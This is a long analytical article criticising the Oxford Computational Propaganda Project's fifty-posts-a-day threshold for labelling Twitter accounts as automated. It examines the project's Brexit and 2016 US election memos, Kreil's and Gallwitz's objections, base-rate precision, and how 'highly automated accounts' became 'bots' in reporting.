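# Criticism of the Oxford Computational Propaganda Project's bot detection and its fifty-posts-a-day rule

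## The Oxford project and its fifty-posts rule

The Computational Propaganda Project was a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. Its members studied how governments, parties and campaigners use social media to influence public opinion. In the early years they focused mostly on automated accounts on Twitter (now X), and from 2016 they published a series of short papers on elections and referendums. They classified an account as "highly automated" if it averaged at least 50 posts a day over the sample period. This fifty-posts rule has drawn a good deal of criticism, chiefly from the data journalist Michael Kreil and the computer scientist Florian Gallwitz, who argue that it wrongly counts very active human users as automated accounts.

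The sociologist Philip Howard led the project. He began working on bots in 2014 with a grant from the US National Science Foundation and took up a chair at Oxford in 2015. The European Research Council gave him €1,980,112 for 2015 to 2020, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The group took the name Computational Propaganda Project in January 2016 and had changed it to Programme on Democracy and Technology by 2021, according to the institute's *Funding Partners* page. Howard wrote the early papers with Bence Kollanyi, a doctoral student in sociology at Corvinus University of Budapest who studied automated accounts and the development of open-source bots. Samuel Woolley of the University of Washington joined them for the American studies.

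### Bots, social bots and the people in between

A bot here means an account whose posts come from software, whether or not it hides the fact. For example, a newspaper account that automatically tweets each new headline is a harmless bot. A social bot is a bot that poses as a person to influence opinion.

Researchers and journalists use the word "bot" inconsistently. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, point out that some scholars call any program that posts and interacts with people on social media a social bot, while others also require it to imitate a human. Press reports on "Russian bots" often included accounts that people ran by hand. The literature also describes cyborgs, which are people assisted by software or software assisted by people. Nobody has settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask, for instance, whether someone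 who schedules tweets through the widely used program Tweetdeck should count as one.

Any bot-detection method can produce false positives, which are human-run accounts classed as bots, and false negatives, which are bots classed as human. Lowering a threshold on posting volume catches more bots but also misclassifies more people.

In their methods sections, Howard and his colleagues describe highly automated accounts as often being either bots with occasional human supervision or accounts that people actively run with the help of scheduling tools. They do not define such accounts as bots there. A campaigner who queues up 60 tweets each morning therefore fits their description, and becomes a false positive only when somebody calls the account a bot. If the campaigner instead makes 60 retweets a day by hand, both "highly automated" and "bot" are wrong.

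### From hashtags to a percentage

The studies follow the same steps. The researchers first choose hashtags, the labels beginning with # that users add to a tweet to mark its subject. Howard and Kollanyi's *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (2016) covers the British referendum of 23 June 2016 on European Union membership. They downloaded two small trial samples, extracted the most common hashtags and settled on 25: ten for Remain, ten for Leave and five neutral. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley's *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (2016) tracked 47 hashtags for the US presidential election that November.

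They then collect the tweets through Twitter's Streaming API, a free channel that let outside programs receive public tweets as they appeared. Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Is the Sample Good Enough?* that once the tweets matching a request exceeded 1% of all tweets at that moment, Twitter passed on only some of them and did not disclose how it picked them. In their test on tweets about Syria, the channel delivered on average 43.5% of each day's matching tweets.

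Kollanyi and his co-authors reached the cap on Election Day, when their server was recording 170,000 tweets an hour. Later work makes the effect on counts of posts per account fairly clear. In *Variation across Scales*, Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020) compared a capped collection with a nearly complete one. The capped collection contained only about 53% of the tweets, and the number of posts per user shrank roughly as if every tweet had the same chance of being dropped. At that rate, an account with 60 matching posts in a day would show up with about 32. The Oxford tallies are therefore minimum counts, and the cap could only have reduced the number of accounts that met the threshold.

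The researchers then count each account's tweets in the sample and report what share of all the tweets came from accounts that reached the threshold. They also break this share down by political camp, using the hashtags in each tweet.

### Fifty a day is a total

In the Brexit note, Howard and Kollanyi use "heavy automation", their term at that point, for accounts posting "at least 50 times a day". They convert this into "350 or more tweets" over the whole sample, so they evidently counted seven days. The sample is dated 5 to 12 June, which is eight calendar dates, but collection perhaps began and ended partway through a day. If the sample did cover eight full days, the threshold was just under 44 posts a day.

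For the US election, the period ran from 1 to 9 November, and here the threshold matches the rule, since fifty tweets a day for nine days is 450. The wording is also more specific. An account needed "450 or more tweets on at least one of these hashtags". This could mean 450 tweets with one particular hashtag, but other passages in the memo suggest it means 450 tweets that each carried at least one hashtag from the list.

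The Brexit note has no such condition in its definition. This makes little practical difference, because the researchers had collected tweets by hashtag and could count only those tweets. In both studies, then, an account had to average about 50 posts a day *on one political subject*, which is stricter than the rule's short form suggests. Somebody who tweeted 80 times a day, 20 of them about the election, did not meet the threshold.

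The rule is looser in another way, because both thresholds are totals over the whole period, although "at least 50 times a day" sounds like a daily habit. Kollanyi and colleagues add the words "on average" in a note to one of their tables. One very busy day can be enough to reach the total. A volunteer who retweeted 450 election posts on 8 November, about one every two minutes for sixteen hours, and posted nothing on the other eight days would count as highly automated. A program that posted every half hour, day and night, would not, because its 48 posts a day would add up to only 432 over the nine days.

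The threshold also depends on the length of the sample. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016), in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Second U.S. Presidential Debate*, applied the rule to four days, so the threshold was 200 tweets. A viewer could reach that in one long evening of retweeting around the debate, but would have needed 450 tweets to qualify in the November sample.

| Event | Sample dates (2016) | Threshold | Share of tweets from accounts at or above it | Number of such accounts |
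|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit referendum | 5–12 June | 350 tweets | 14.0% | not given |
| Second US debate | 9–12 October | 200 tweets | 26.1% | 7,260 |
| US election | 1–9 November | 450 tweets | 17.9% | 4,160 |

The share rose from 23.3% to 27.2% across the three presidential debates, then dropped to 17.9% for the election. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the longer sample period and partly to operators switching off their accounts after the vote. The series is not a reliable record of changes in automation, because a short sample centred on a single event also counts people who posted heavily on only one night.

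### What the two studies found

In the Brexit sample, accounts over the threshold posted 179,083 of 1,278,410 tweets, or 14.0%. They posted 15.1% of the tweets with only Remain hashtags, 14.7% of those with only Leave hashtags, and 5.7% of those with only neutral hashtags. Accounts that openly identified themselves as bots posted 1,531 tweets, about 0.1% of the total. Howard and Kollanyi do not say how many accounts passed the threshold, but since each posted at least 350 tweets, there can hardly have been many more than 500.

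A different number from the same note became better known. In the abstract, Howard and Kollanyi write that less than 1% of accounts generated "almost a third of all the messages", and they list this among their findings about political bots. The figure refers to accounts that tweeted at least 100 times during the week, or roughly 14 times a day, and is unrelated to the fifty-posts rule. Fewer than 2,000 accounts tweeted that often, and they produced 32% of the traffic, but the body of the note says that most of them were not bots. The abstract omits this, and *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019) misreads the figure as meaning that political bots generated almost one-third of all content.

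The American study was much larger, covering 18,910,250 tweets from more than 3.7 million accounts. Only 4,160 accounts, or about one in 900, were over the threshold, but they sent 17.9% of the tweets. They sent 22.9% of the tweets with exclusively pro-Trump hashtags and 13.6% of those with exclusively pro-Clinton ones. Because there were nearly three times as many pro-Trump tweets as pro-Clinton tweets overall, the highly automated accounts sent about five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton tweet.

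A share of 17.9% is about 3.38 million tweets. Divided among 4,160 accounts, that is some 814 each over nine days, or 90 a day. But the tweets were very unevenly distributed. The 20 busiest accounts each posted more than 1,300 a day, close to one a minute around the clock, and it is hard to see how a person could do that by hand. The 100 busiest together posted around 450,000. The remaining 4,060 accounts averaged roughly 720 tweets over the nine days, or 80 a day.

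Eighty posts a day is five an hour for somebody awake for sixteen hours. A committed supporter could keep that up in the last week of a campaign when most of the posts are retweets, which take a click or two. Most of the accounts behind the headline figure therefore posted at a pace where volume alone is much weaker evidence of automation than it is at the highest rates, though this doesn't show that people ran them.

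### Quick publication

The American papers are data memos, the project's name for short analyses of current events that had not gone through peer review. The Brexit paper is labelled a "research note". All the papers came out quickly. Howard and Kollanyi stopped collecting data on 12 June and submitted the Brexit note on 20 June, three days before the referendum. The memo on the second debate is dated the day of the third debate, and the one on the election appeared eight days after its sample ended.

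The project released its memos quickly by design. In *Computational Propaganda*, his description of the project for the European Research Council, Howard (2015) promised "real-time" social science for journalists, policy experts and the interested public. In its *FAQs*, the Oxford Internet Institute attributes this speed to a responsibility to contribute to public life at critical moments such as elections. It adds that the researchers sought informal comments from other academics before release, and that later peer-reviewed work built on the memos.

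Counting posts suits this way of working because it needs no labelled examples to train a program and no inspection of profiles, and anyone with the same tweets can repeat it. In the same grant description, Howard called bot detection one of the most computationally difficult tasks and said it often requires human judgement. He wrote that social media companies used an algorithm to pick out accounts that published too quickly, and that increasingly a person had to confirm the result before the company acted. The fifty-posts rule resembles the algorithm's step but doesn't include human confirmation.

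### The authors' own caveats

Howard, Kollanyi and Woolley acknowledged both kinds of error from the start. They wrote that extremely active people might reach the threshold, especially if they just retweeted what they found in their feeds, and that some bots might escape it by lying dormant or tweeting only occasionally. In the election memo they wrote that some of the 4,160 accounts were probably not bots. Some press coverage repeated the warning about very active humans, including Motherboard's *Twitter election bots hide tons of reply spam behind boring themed accounts*, which described the memo on the first debate.

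The papers don't estimate how common either error was, and they cite no study for the number 50. The Brexit note comes closest to justifying it when it remarks that, "anecdotally", people find it difficult to keep up such a rapid pace without some automation, though this remark follows a passage on accounts with 100 tweets a week, or only about 14 a day. Howard was less guarded with reporters. In IBTimes UK's *Will Trump's Twitter bot army outpace Clinton during the third debate?* he gave more than 50 tweets a day as a good baseline for spotting bots. The project later used the term "amplifier accounts", which explicitly includes people.

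Howard and Kollanyi looked closely at the ten accounts that tweeted most about the referendum. They judged that seven were almost certainly bots and two more were bots with a little human attention. The tenth account probably used some automation and belonged to the UK Independence Party, which campaigned for Leave. This is decent evidence about the most active accounts, but neither their paper nor the election memo includes a similar check on accounts near 50 posts a day. Kreil later tested the rule itself.

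## Does posting fifty times a day show automation?

On the web page for a talk he gave in Sofia in November 2019, Kreil calls the threshold of 50 posts a day "a pure assertion" that nobody had scientifically tested. He adds that a person can easily post that much without software. He is disputing the first inference in the Oxford studies, that an account posting this often uses automation.

### People above the threshold

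Kreil names three people who post more than fifty times a day: the journalist Glenn Greenwald, with 50.2 tweets a day, the author Cory Doctorow, with 142.2, and Johannes Kahrs, then a member of the German parliament, with up to 300. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a written statement on social bots, Gallwitz (2020) also names Kahrs and adds the meteorologist Jörg Kachelmann. Gallwitz calls the threshold arbitrary and writes that countless people regularly exceed it, some many times over.

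Gallwitz also describes an account that came under suspicion during a Canadian election campaign because it had at times posted an extremely high number of tweets and retweets. A little research showed that it belonged to a university-educated Canadian pensioner, whose profile gave their real name and career.

The critics don't show that these people made every post by hand, and somebody who posts 142 times a day may well use a scheduling tool. Their figures also appear to cover everything a person posts, not just tweets with tracked hashtags. At his average rate, Greenwald would post about 452 tweets in the nine days of the US election sample, so he would miss the threshold of 450 if three of them lacked a tracked hashtag. Doctorow would post about 1,280 and would reach the threshold if a little over a third of them had tracked hashtags. Kahrs would reach it in two days at his peak rate,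 provided that he was tweeting about the tracked subject.

So at least some real people could plausibly reach the threshold in a campaign. But a few well-known names can't show how common such people are. Kreil then looked for them in a much larger group.

### Kreil's test on verified accounts

Kreil tested the rule on verified accounts, whose owners had proved their identity to Twitter. He reasoned that none of them could be social bots, so the rule would be wrong about every one it flagged. He collected all the tweets from 306,954 verified accounts over nine days, from 20 to 28 November 2018. Of these accounts, 4,475, or 1.46%, posted at least 450 times, an average of at least fifty times a day. They produced 4.1 million of the 13.3 million tweets collected, or 30.7%.

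Kreil then compared these results with those of the US election memo, in which 0.11% of accounts passed the threshold and sent 17.9% of the tweets. If every account that passed the threshold were a bot, bots would be about 13 times as common among accounts whose owners had proven their identity as among accounts tweeting about the election. Kreil argues that only a flaw in the method can explain this.

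But the two studies counted different things. Kreil quotes the Oxford definition, including its condition about hashtags, but counts every tweet on any subject. The accounts in his group averaged 43 tweets over the nine days. Those in the election sample averaged about five, because Kollanyi and colleagues left out untagged tweets and included everyone who had used a tracked hashtag even once. With over eight times as many tweets per account, Kreil was bound to find more accounts above 450 tweets, whatever the number of bots.

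Another count suggests how large this effect can be. *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, an article from First Draft, an organisation that worked with newsrooms on online misinformation, covers the British general election of June 2017. It took two random samples of 5,000 accounts, one of accounts that had mentioned the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and one of accounts that had mentioned the prime minister, Theresa May. The accounts' timelines showed that almost 7% of the Corbyn sample and more than 10% of the May sample averaged more than 50 tweets a day, counting tweets on all subjects.

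| Count | Tweets that counted towards the threshold | Accounts at or above it | Their share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kollanyi and colleagues, US election | with tracked hashtags | 0.11% | 17.9% |
| Kreil, verified accounts | all | 1.46% | 30.7% |
| First Draft, accounts mentioning Corbyn | all | almost 7% | over 19% of mentions |
| First Draft, accounts mentioning May | all | over 10% | 22% of mentions |

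Accounts that mention a party leader are probably busier than average, so the difference in samples explains part of the gap. But the British shares are about 60 to 90 times the American share, and much of that difference more likely comes from counting all tweets than from a sudden increase in bots. Kreil's comparison of 1.46% with 0.11% therefore doesn't support his conclusion.

Another weakness of his test is that verification established who owned an account but not how the owner posted. Kreil mentions companies and media outlets among the owners. If half of the 4,475 accounts were automatic news feeds, the rule would be right about automation in half the cases. Kreil doesn't break the accounts down into people and organisations, so his result is not a false-positive rate for the label "highly automated". He published his code and data, so others could examine a sample.

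A fairer version would take the verified accounts in an election sample, leave out the organisations and count only tweets with tracked hashtags. It would almost certainly give a figure well below 1.46%.

The test shows that posting volume cannot separate authentic accounts from fake ones. Thousands of accounts with known owners posted at this pace. They averaged about 102 tweets a day, slightly more than the roughly 90 averaged by the accounts that the Oxford researchers called highly automated. Treating 50 tweets a day as a sign of a false identity would therefore be wrong for nearly all of the accounts with known owners. Yoel Roth of Twitter similarly wrote on the company's blog that when his team studied very active users, some turned out to be spam or fake accounts, but many were people "using Twitter in unexpected ways". Twitter had an interest in playing down bots, but it could also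 see far more about each account than outside researchers could.

### The project's defence

In its FAQs, the Oxford Internet Institute defends the threshold by saying that its researchers have identified very few human users who average more than 49.5 tweets a day (presumably the lowest average that rounds to 50). It also argues that more complex machine-learning methods, in which a program learns from labelled examples, produce similar numbers of false positives.

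The institute refers readers to two peer-reviewed papers for more detail. One is very probably *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information over Social Media* (Bradshaw, Howard and colleagues, 2019), because it makes the same defence in nearly the same words. The researchers add that they counted only tweets with the tracked political hashtags. They found very few people above 49.5 such tweets a day, and write that they chose the threshold to reflect this finding. The hashtag condition answers part of the criticism, because Greenwald's and Doctorow's totals are not limited to tweets with those hashtags.

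That finding would give the threshold some basis, but the article's main text contains no figures to support it. Bradshaw and colleagues don't say there how many accounts they examined, how they identified the human ones or how many of those passed. It is also unclear when they made the finding, and Howard and Kollanyi were already using the threshold in June 2016.

The FAQs and the article make different arguments about machine learning. According to the FAQs, the other methods yield similar numbers of *false* positives. In the article, Bradshaw and colleagues write only of similar numbers of positives, which include both correctly and incorrectly flagged accounts. Two methods can flag the same number of accounts but make very different numbers of mistakes. For the 2016 US election, even the totals differed widely. Kreil points out that a team from the University of Southern California and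 Indiana University used machine learning and classed 14.4% of accounts as bots.

The version in the FAQs would give the rule little support even if it were correct, because the share of false positives depends on the size of the list. Two thousand false positives would be half of a list of 4,000 accounts, but only one in 200 of a list of 400,000. Matching a rival method's results is also weak evidence for the rule if that method is unreliable.

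Bradshaw and colleagues report one manual check of the rule, using seven days of tweets around the January 2018 State of the Union address, the US president's annual speech to Congress. Only 15 of 532,000 accounts exceeded the threshold. These accounts averaged about 66 tweets a day, and most were spam bots that used popular hashtags to advertise goods and services. So the rule correctly identified automation in most of these cases, even though the accounts' average was not far above fifty.

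But fifteen accounts is a very small sample, and a speech doesn't mobilise volunteers the way the last week of a presidential campaign does. The article contains no comparable inspection for the 2016 election. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that Twitter's action against fake accounts may explain the drop between the two events, but a fall in the number of enthusiastic supporters would have the same effect on post counts.

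Kollanyi could also have tested the threshold in his later research, because he assembled a set of known bots. *A közösségi média kommunikáció automatizációja* (Kollányi 2022), the summary of his doctoral thesis on automated communication in social media, describes how he matched 321 Twitter bots to their publicly available source code and downloaded about 500,000 of their tweets. The summary includes no test of the fifty-posts rule. Such data could show what share of known bots post fewer than 50 times a day, which is the false negative rate. To find the false positives, he would also have needed a set of accounts known to be human.

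### Few humans pass, but how many of those who pass are human?

Someone looking at a list of flagged accounts needs to know the rule's precision, which is the share of those accounts that are bots. Even if the institute is right that very few people post this much, that share can be low when people greatly outnumber bots.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 are bots. Half of the bots and 0.1% of the people reach the threshold.

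| Hypothetical sample | Accounts | Reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 1,000 | 500 |
| People | 999,000 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,499 |

Of the 1,499 flagged accounts, 500 are bots, so the precision is about 33%. The other two thirds belong to people, even though only one person in 1,000 reaches the threshold.

Other assumptions give much higher precision. With 10,000 bots and the same pass rates, the rule would flag 5,000 bots and 990 people, for a precision of 83%. Precision would also be about 83% with 1,000 bots if only 0.01% of people passed. The 2016 memo has no estimate of how many bots there were or how many people passed, so the rule's precision could be high or low.

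The memo's totals also make the institute's statement that "very few humans" post this often less informative than it sounds. If all 4,160 flagged accounts had belonged to people, the rule would have caught no bots, yet about 99.9% of people would still have stayed below the threshold. This case is unrealistic, but it shows that the rarity of such people in the whole sample is no evidence for the rule. The rule's accuracy depends on how rare they are among the flagged accounts, and finding that out requires examining a random sample of those accounts.

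### Volume as a first filter

High volume is more useful for choosing which accounts to look at, and First Draft's article gives a good reason to start there. Anyone running an automated campaign wants a large number of posts, and can get them from a few accounts that post a lot or from many that post a little. Using many accounts costs much more, so operators can't easily avoid detection by posting less from each one. The author therefore calls Oxford's definition "generally right, workable and credible", while noting that it sometimes flags prolific journalists.

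In the same article, the author counts the accounts above 50 tweets a day and then calls them "automated mentioners". Yet 76 to 79% of their tweets were retweets and the rest were mostly normal-looking replies, which is at least compatible with very keen human supporters. First Draft's *How to spot a bot (or not)* is more careful and treats volume as one indicator among several, alongside a high percentage of retweets and unusual posting times. It also warns that journalists and news organisations may look like bots because they post so often.

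Other investigators use different thresholds. DFRLab's *#BotSpot* (2017), a guide from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, treats 72 tweets a day as suspicious, which is one every ten minutes for twelve hours, and more than 144 as highly suspicious. Its example is an account that amplified pro-Kremlin messages and averaged 705 tweets a day over 288 days. DFRLab divides an account's total tweets by its age, so its threshold isn't directly comparable with Oxford's. A person who posts 50 tagged political tweets a day during a campaign may well post more than 72 in all, but would have to average that many over the account's whole life to meet DFRLab's threshold. Doctorow, at 142.2, would be suspicious by this standard and just short of highly suspicious. However, volume is only one of twelve signs in the guide, and another is how little personal information the account gives.

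Beatson, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Automation on Twitter*, combined DFRLab's threshold with other signs. They collected about 1.2 million tweets connected with #FBPE, a hashtag of British opponents of Brexit, and scored the accounts on seven criteria, including an average of more than 72 tweets a day, a default profile picture, a missing biography and a share of retweets above 90%. They found 324 accounts that met at least five criteria, and Twitter later suspended 56 of them, or 17%. A stricter standard did no better, as Twitter suspended two of the 16 accounts that met six or more.

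Their other method used volume as a first step. They picked out 2,309 accounts that averaged more than 72 tweets a day and had been active when traffic peaked, then looked for patterns. An unusual number had been created in January 2019, just as activity around the hashtag rose sharply. This led them to 290 suspicious accounts, of which Twitter suspended 111, or 38%. Looking more closely at timing evidently helped in a way that a checklist did not.

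Suspension is a rough measure, because Twitter didn't explain its decisions and may not have suspended every bot. The two methods also don't agree very well, since only 55 accounts appeared on both lists. Beatson and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot be certain that an account is a bot unless Twitter confirms it.

In 2024 the campaign group Global Witness used posting volume in a similar way before the British general election. Its investigators looked at up to 500 tweets for each of several hashtags, mostly about migration and climate change. They considered an account suspicious only if it showed at least three warning signs, one of which had to be very high activity: more than 200 tweets a day in the last year, or an average above 60 a day over the account's lifetime. The other signs included few followers, a profile picture that didn't show the owner and a feed made up almost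 entirely of retweets. They then checked each account by hand and removed any that a real person seemed to control.

In Gallwitz's experience, this last step is often quick. He recommends hiding an account's retweets and reading what is left, since sensible replies, irony and comments on the day's news usually reveal a human author. An account that posts nothing original is harder to judge, so the other signs matter more.

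Ten accounts remained after Global Witness's checks. Together they had posted more than 60,000 tweets since the election was announced about six weeks before the vote, and each had posted over 200 on some days. Global Witness still calls them only "bot-like", because people outside the platform often cannot know for sure whether an account is automated.

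## From high automation to bots and manipulation

Even if every account above the threshold used software to post, that would not show that the accounts were bots or that somebody was using them to manipulate opinion. The Oxford researchers and the press claimed both.

### Four ways to reach fifty posts

At least four kinds of account can pass the threshold during a campaign.

| Account | Uses automation | Bot | Social bot |
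|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who retweets by hand | no | no | no |
| Campaigner who writes posts and schedules them | yes | no | no |
| Newspaper feed that tweets every headline | yes | yes | no |
| Program that posts political messages under an invented person's name | yes | yes | yes |

All four can have the same post count. Manipulation is also separate from automation, because someone can deceive people by running ten invented identities by hand, and the newspaper feed is automated without deceiving anyone.

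Gallwitz bases his definition of a social bot on a 2017 study by the German parliament's office of technology assessment. By this definition, an account must interact with other users automatically, pretend to be a real person and try to influence opinion. For Gallwitz, even a program that only retweets or likes posts containing certain keywords would meet the first condition.

His example of harmless automation is the account of Daniel Schwerd, a former member of the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. A web service automatically posts links there to parliamentary news and to articles from the satirical magazine *Der Postillon*. At first glance Schwerd seems to have recommended each link himself, though Twitter shows the service's name to anyone who opens the tweet. The account is partly automated and some of the automatic posts concern politics, but Schwerd is a real person using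 his own name, and the software doesn't interact with anybody.

Gallwitz's definition of social bots also excludes some accounts that deceive people. He describes about 70 fake accounts that BuzzFeed exposed in 2018. They praised homeopathy in recurring phrases, and one person probably ran them, perhaps partly with software. He doesn't count them as social bots because they apparently didn't interact automatically with real users. That definition seems too narrow for a study of manipulation. If software did the posting, these accounts combined automation, false identities and an attempt to influence opinion.

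BuzzFeed News' *Meet The 29-Year-Old Trying To Become The King Of Mexican Fake News* describes a clearer case. Carlos Merlo, the founder of a Mexican marketing firm, showed a reporter how his software posted prewritten tweets from a spreadsheet through fake accounts. All the tweets carried a hashtag that promoted his firm. The reporter learned from Merlo who controlled the accounts, how they worked and what they were for, none of which can be determined from a post count.

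### From "highly automated" to "bot"

Kollanyi and colleagues concede in the results section of their memo on the US election that some accounts above the threshold were probably not bots. They still conclude that "political bot activity reached an all-time high for the 2016 campaign". They do not estimate how many of the accounts above the threshold were bots, so they have no figure for bot activity.

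They have no earlier campaign to compare it with either. Their summary covers the three debates and the election, all within about seven weeks. The highly automated share of tweets was lowest in the election sample. They support the claim by noting that the gap between pro-Trump and pro-Clinton tweets from highly automated accounts widened from 4:1 to 5:1. The exact ratios were 4.4, 4.2, 6.9 and 4.9, so the gap peaked at the third debate and then narrowed.

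The wording had already shifted from automation to bots in the Brexit note. Howard and Kollanyi conclude that bots produced "a noticeable portion of all the traffic" about the referendum, although the 14.0% they measured came from accounts with "heavy automation". They also say that political bots had a "small but strategic role", but the three findings they list in support don't concern strategy: Leave hashtags dominated, levels of automation differed, and a few accounts sent many of the tweets.

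News coverage went further, and the institute put some of it on its own website. *A third of pro-Trump tweets are generated by bots* (Howard, 2016) presented a CNN report on the first debate. According to the text, "bots and highly automated accounts" drove 33% of pro-Trump traffic and 22% of Clinton's. The headline attributes the whole third to bots.

Three weeks later, the Oxford Internet Institute published *How pro-Trump Twitter bots are still manipulating the 2016 conversation* (2016), which reproduces part of a Daily Dot article. It describes more than a quarter of the tweets around the last debate as "likely the work of bots" and defines bots as programs that tweet from predetermined scripts. This description leaves out campaigners who use scheduling tools, and the headline adds the claim that the bots are manipulating the conversation. The news outlets may well have written both headlines,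 but the institute published them without a correction.

Some reporters came to see the cautious term "highly automated accounts" as a synonym for the blunt "bots." In *How Bots Win Friends and Influence People*, which covers a talk Howard gave to science journalists in June 2017, Laursen writes that Howard "calls bots 'highly automated accounts'" in his academic writing.

### Evidence that some accounts were bots

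Howard and Kollanyi inspected the ten busiest accounts in the Brexit sample and judged seven to be near-certain bots, which is the best evidence in the project's favour. They also named examples, so others can check them. The busiest accounts on each side, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, wrote nothing of their own and mechanically retweeted their side's messages. A long-running pro-Palestinian account, @Col_Connaughton, had apparently switched to supporting Leave, and @Rotenyahu retweeted its posts.

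To judge whether a tweet came from a bot, they considered which platform the account had used to send it, as some platforms serve mainly bots. The platform is better evidence than volume because it bears on how an account posts, but this test can miss a lot of bots. Accounts that had "bot" in their handle or used a known bot-launching platform sent only 1,531 tweets. Seven bots above the threshold would have sent at least 2,450, so the test must have missed some of the seven.

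Twitter later suspended some of the likely bots, and Howard and Kollanyi took this to mean that the company agreed with them. The suspensions are weak confirmation, since Twitter also suspends people who break its rules.

The ten inspected accounts were also far from typical. The top 100 averaged over 170 tweets a day, more than three times the threshold, and these ten were the most extreme of them. Even a random sample of ten would have been too small. If people ran 26% of the flagged accounts by hand, about one in twenty samples of that size would include no human-run accounts. A random sample of 100 would usually have put the share of bots within ten percentage points of the true figure, provided the researchers could identify bots correctly.

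Laursen reports that every now and then Howard also wrote to suspected accounts and accused them of being bots, and that "once in a while" a human replied to deny it. So he was willing to test his suspicions, and sometimes found he was wrong. A lack of reply is much weaker evidence, because many people would ignore a stranger's accusation. If one person in ten answered, each reply would represent ten people among the accused accounts. The article doesn't say how many accounts he contacted or how he chose them.

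An account can also be a bot without being a social bot. Retweeting by keyword would satisfy Gallwitz's first condition, but the names @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay sound like slogans, and Howard and Kollanyi don't say that either account posed as a person. They do say that the two accounts followed a similar algorithm, and the matching names make it plausible that one person built both. If so, that person probably wasn't trying to swing the referendum, since the accounts supported opposite sides.

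### Was the automation "deliberate and strategic"?

Kollanyi and colleagues conclude that the use of automated accounts in the American campaign was "deliberate and strategic", most clearly among pro-Trump campaigners and programmers. They say this group timed its output around the debates, "colonized" pro-Clinton hashtags and switched off its automation after Election Day.

Their data show that highly automated accounts sent between 20 and 25% of election tweets during waking hours in the days before the vote, and that these accounts' output fell significantly on 9 November. But volunteers also stop campaigning when a campaign ends, and an account that moved to hashtags outside the sample would look as if its owner had switched it off. The sample ended that day, too early to tell whether an account had stopped for good or only paused. The researchers could have checked the accounts' full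 timelines a week later.

The evidence about hashtags is also weak. The percentages in the memo imply that 9.3% of tweets from highly automated accounts combined hashtags from both camps, compared with 6.6% of tweets from everyone else. Accounts below the threshold sent about three quarters of all such tweets, so ordinary users combined the hashtags too. The combinations also don't show which camp was invading the other's conversation. The researchers counted #Trump as pro-Trump and #NeverTrump as pro-Clinton, and an opponent of Trump could easily use both in one tweet. As for timing, a televised debate gives human viewers an obvious reason to post at the same moment.

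The researchers later retreated from the claim about who was responsible. In 2019, Bradshaw and colleagues, including Howard and Kollanyi, re-examined the same nine days of tweets. They wrote that they could not attribute the accounts to any political actor with certainty, or determine whether a campaign, a candidate or outsiders had run them. If so, the earlier data could not have shown what "pro-Trump campaigners and programmers" intended either.

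Howard's team had other evidence that people organise bots for political purposes. According to Laursen, informants put the team in touch with programmers of bot networks, and the team learned that operators usually rent the networks out instead of selling them. Operators keep them because older profiles with more varied activity are harder for the platforms to detect. This evidence makes organised automation more credible in general, but it doesn't connect the programmers to the accounts in the election sample. It also suggests that the better bots may not post heavily on a single subject, in which case the fifty-posts rule would miss them.

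Motherboard's article on election bots has stronger evidence of coordination, though on a much smaller scale. The Electome, a project at the MIT Media Lab, found about a dozen accounts that repeatedly posted the same sentence about immigration, with the same unusual capitalization, and linked to the same video. Related accounts posted harmless pictures of burgers, geese or trains on their own pages while filling the replies to public figures with anti-Clinton videos. At least two of the three accounts described in detail went silent on the same day and started again early the next. The identical text, shared videos and harmless pictures point to common control and some concealment. Still, the Electome team called the accounts only "apparently at least somewhat automated", and could not say how common such accounts were or what effect they had.

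### The many meanings of "bot"

A warning about loose use of the word "bot" came partly from Oxford. Robert Gorwa, of the university's Department of Politics and International Relations, had written a working paper on Poland for the Computational Propaganda Project in 2017. A year later he and Guilbeault published their typology, which separates several things people call bots: crawlers that index web pages, chatbots, spambots, social bots, and accounts that mix human and automated control. They reserve "sockpuppet" for fake identities that people operate by hand.

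Gorwa and Guilbeault recommend asking how an account works, what it does and what somebody uses it for. In Schwerd's case, a web service attached to a real person's account posts links, and he uses it to share news. @ivotestay is a program that retweets in support of Remain. The fifty-posts rule measures only how much an account posts, which is part of the second question. For Gorwa and Guilbeault, perhaps the most important question about how an account works is whether the supposed bot is software at all.

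The Brexit note contains an example of the confusion Gorwa and Guilbeault describe. After listing countries with "robotic lobbying", Howard and Kollanyi cite an estimate that bots make up over 60% of all online traffic. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that such estimates mostly count crawlers and similar programs, which never interact with anyone on social media. The figure is therefore very probably irrelevant to political bots.

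Some accounts are hard to classify even with careful definitions. During the 2017 British general election, people volunteered their real profiles for automated political messages. Software wrote to other users under the volunteers' names, so these accounts don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds in the table. Gorwa and Guilbeault also warn that a vague definition would let platforms remove almost any account they disliked, and that some governments already dismiss dissidents as "bots".

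### Amplifier accounts

The project changed its vocabulary between 2018 and 2019. In *News and Political Information Consumption in Mexico*, Glowacki, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) wrote of "high frequency tweeting". Hedman, Sivnert and colleagues (2018) used the same phrase that September in *News and Political Information Consumption in Sweden*. The phrase is accurate because it describes what the researchers counted without implying that software was involved.

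The term "amplifier accounts" was in use by May 2019. *Junk News During the EU Parliamentary Elections* (Marchal, Kollanyi and colleagues, 2019) cited the 2016 Brexit note as evidence of "amplifier accounts", although that note refers to bots and heavy automation. In July the term appeared in the abstract of a journal article, *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information During Three European Elections* (Neudert, Howard and Kollanyi, 2019), which reported that such accounts drove low to medium levels of traffic in France, Britain and Germany. The change in wording followed Kreil's public criticism, but the criticism may not have caused it. Bradshaw and colleagues trace the idea to two works from 2017, one by Woolley and Guilbeault.

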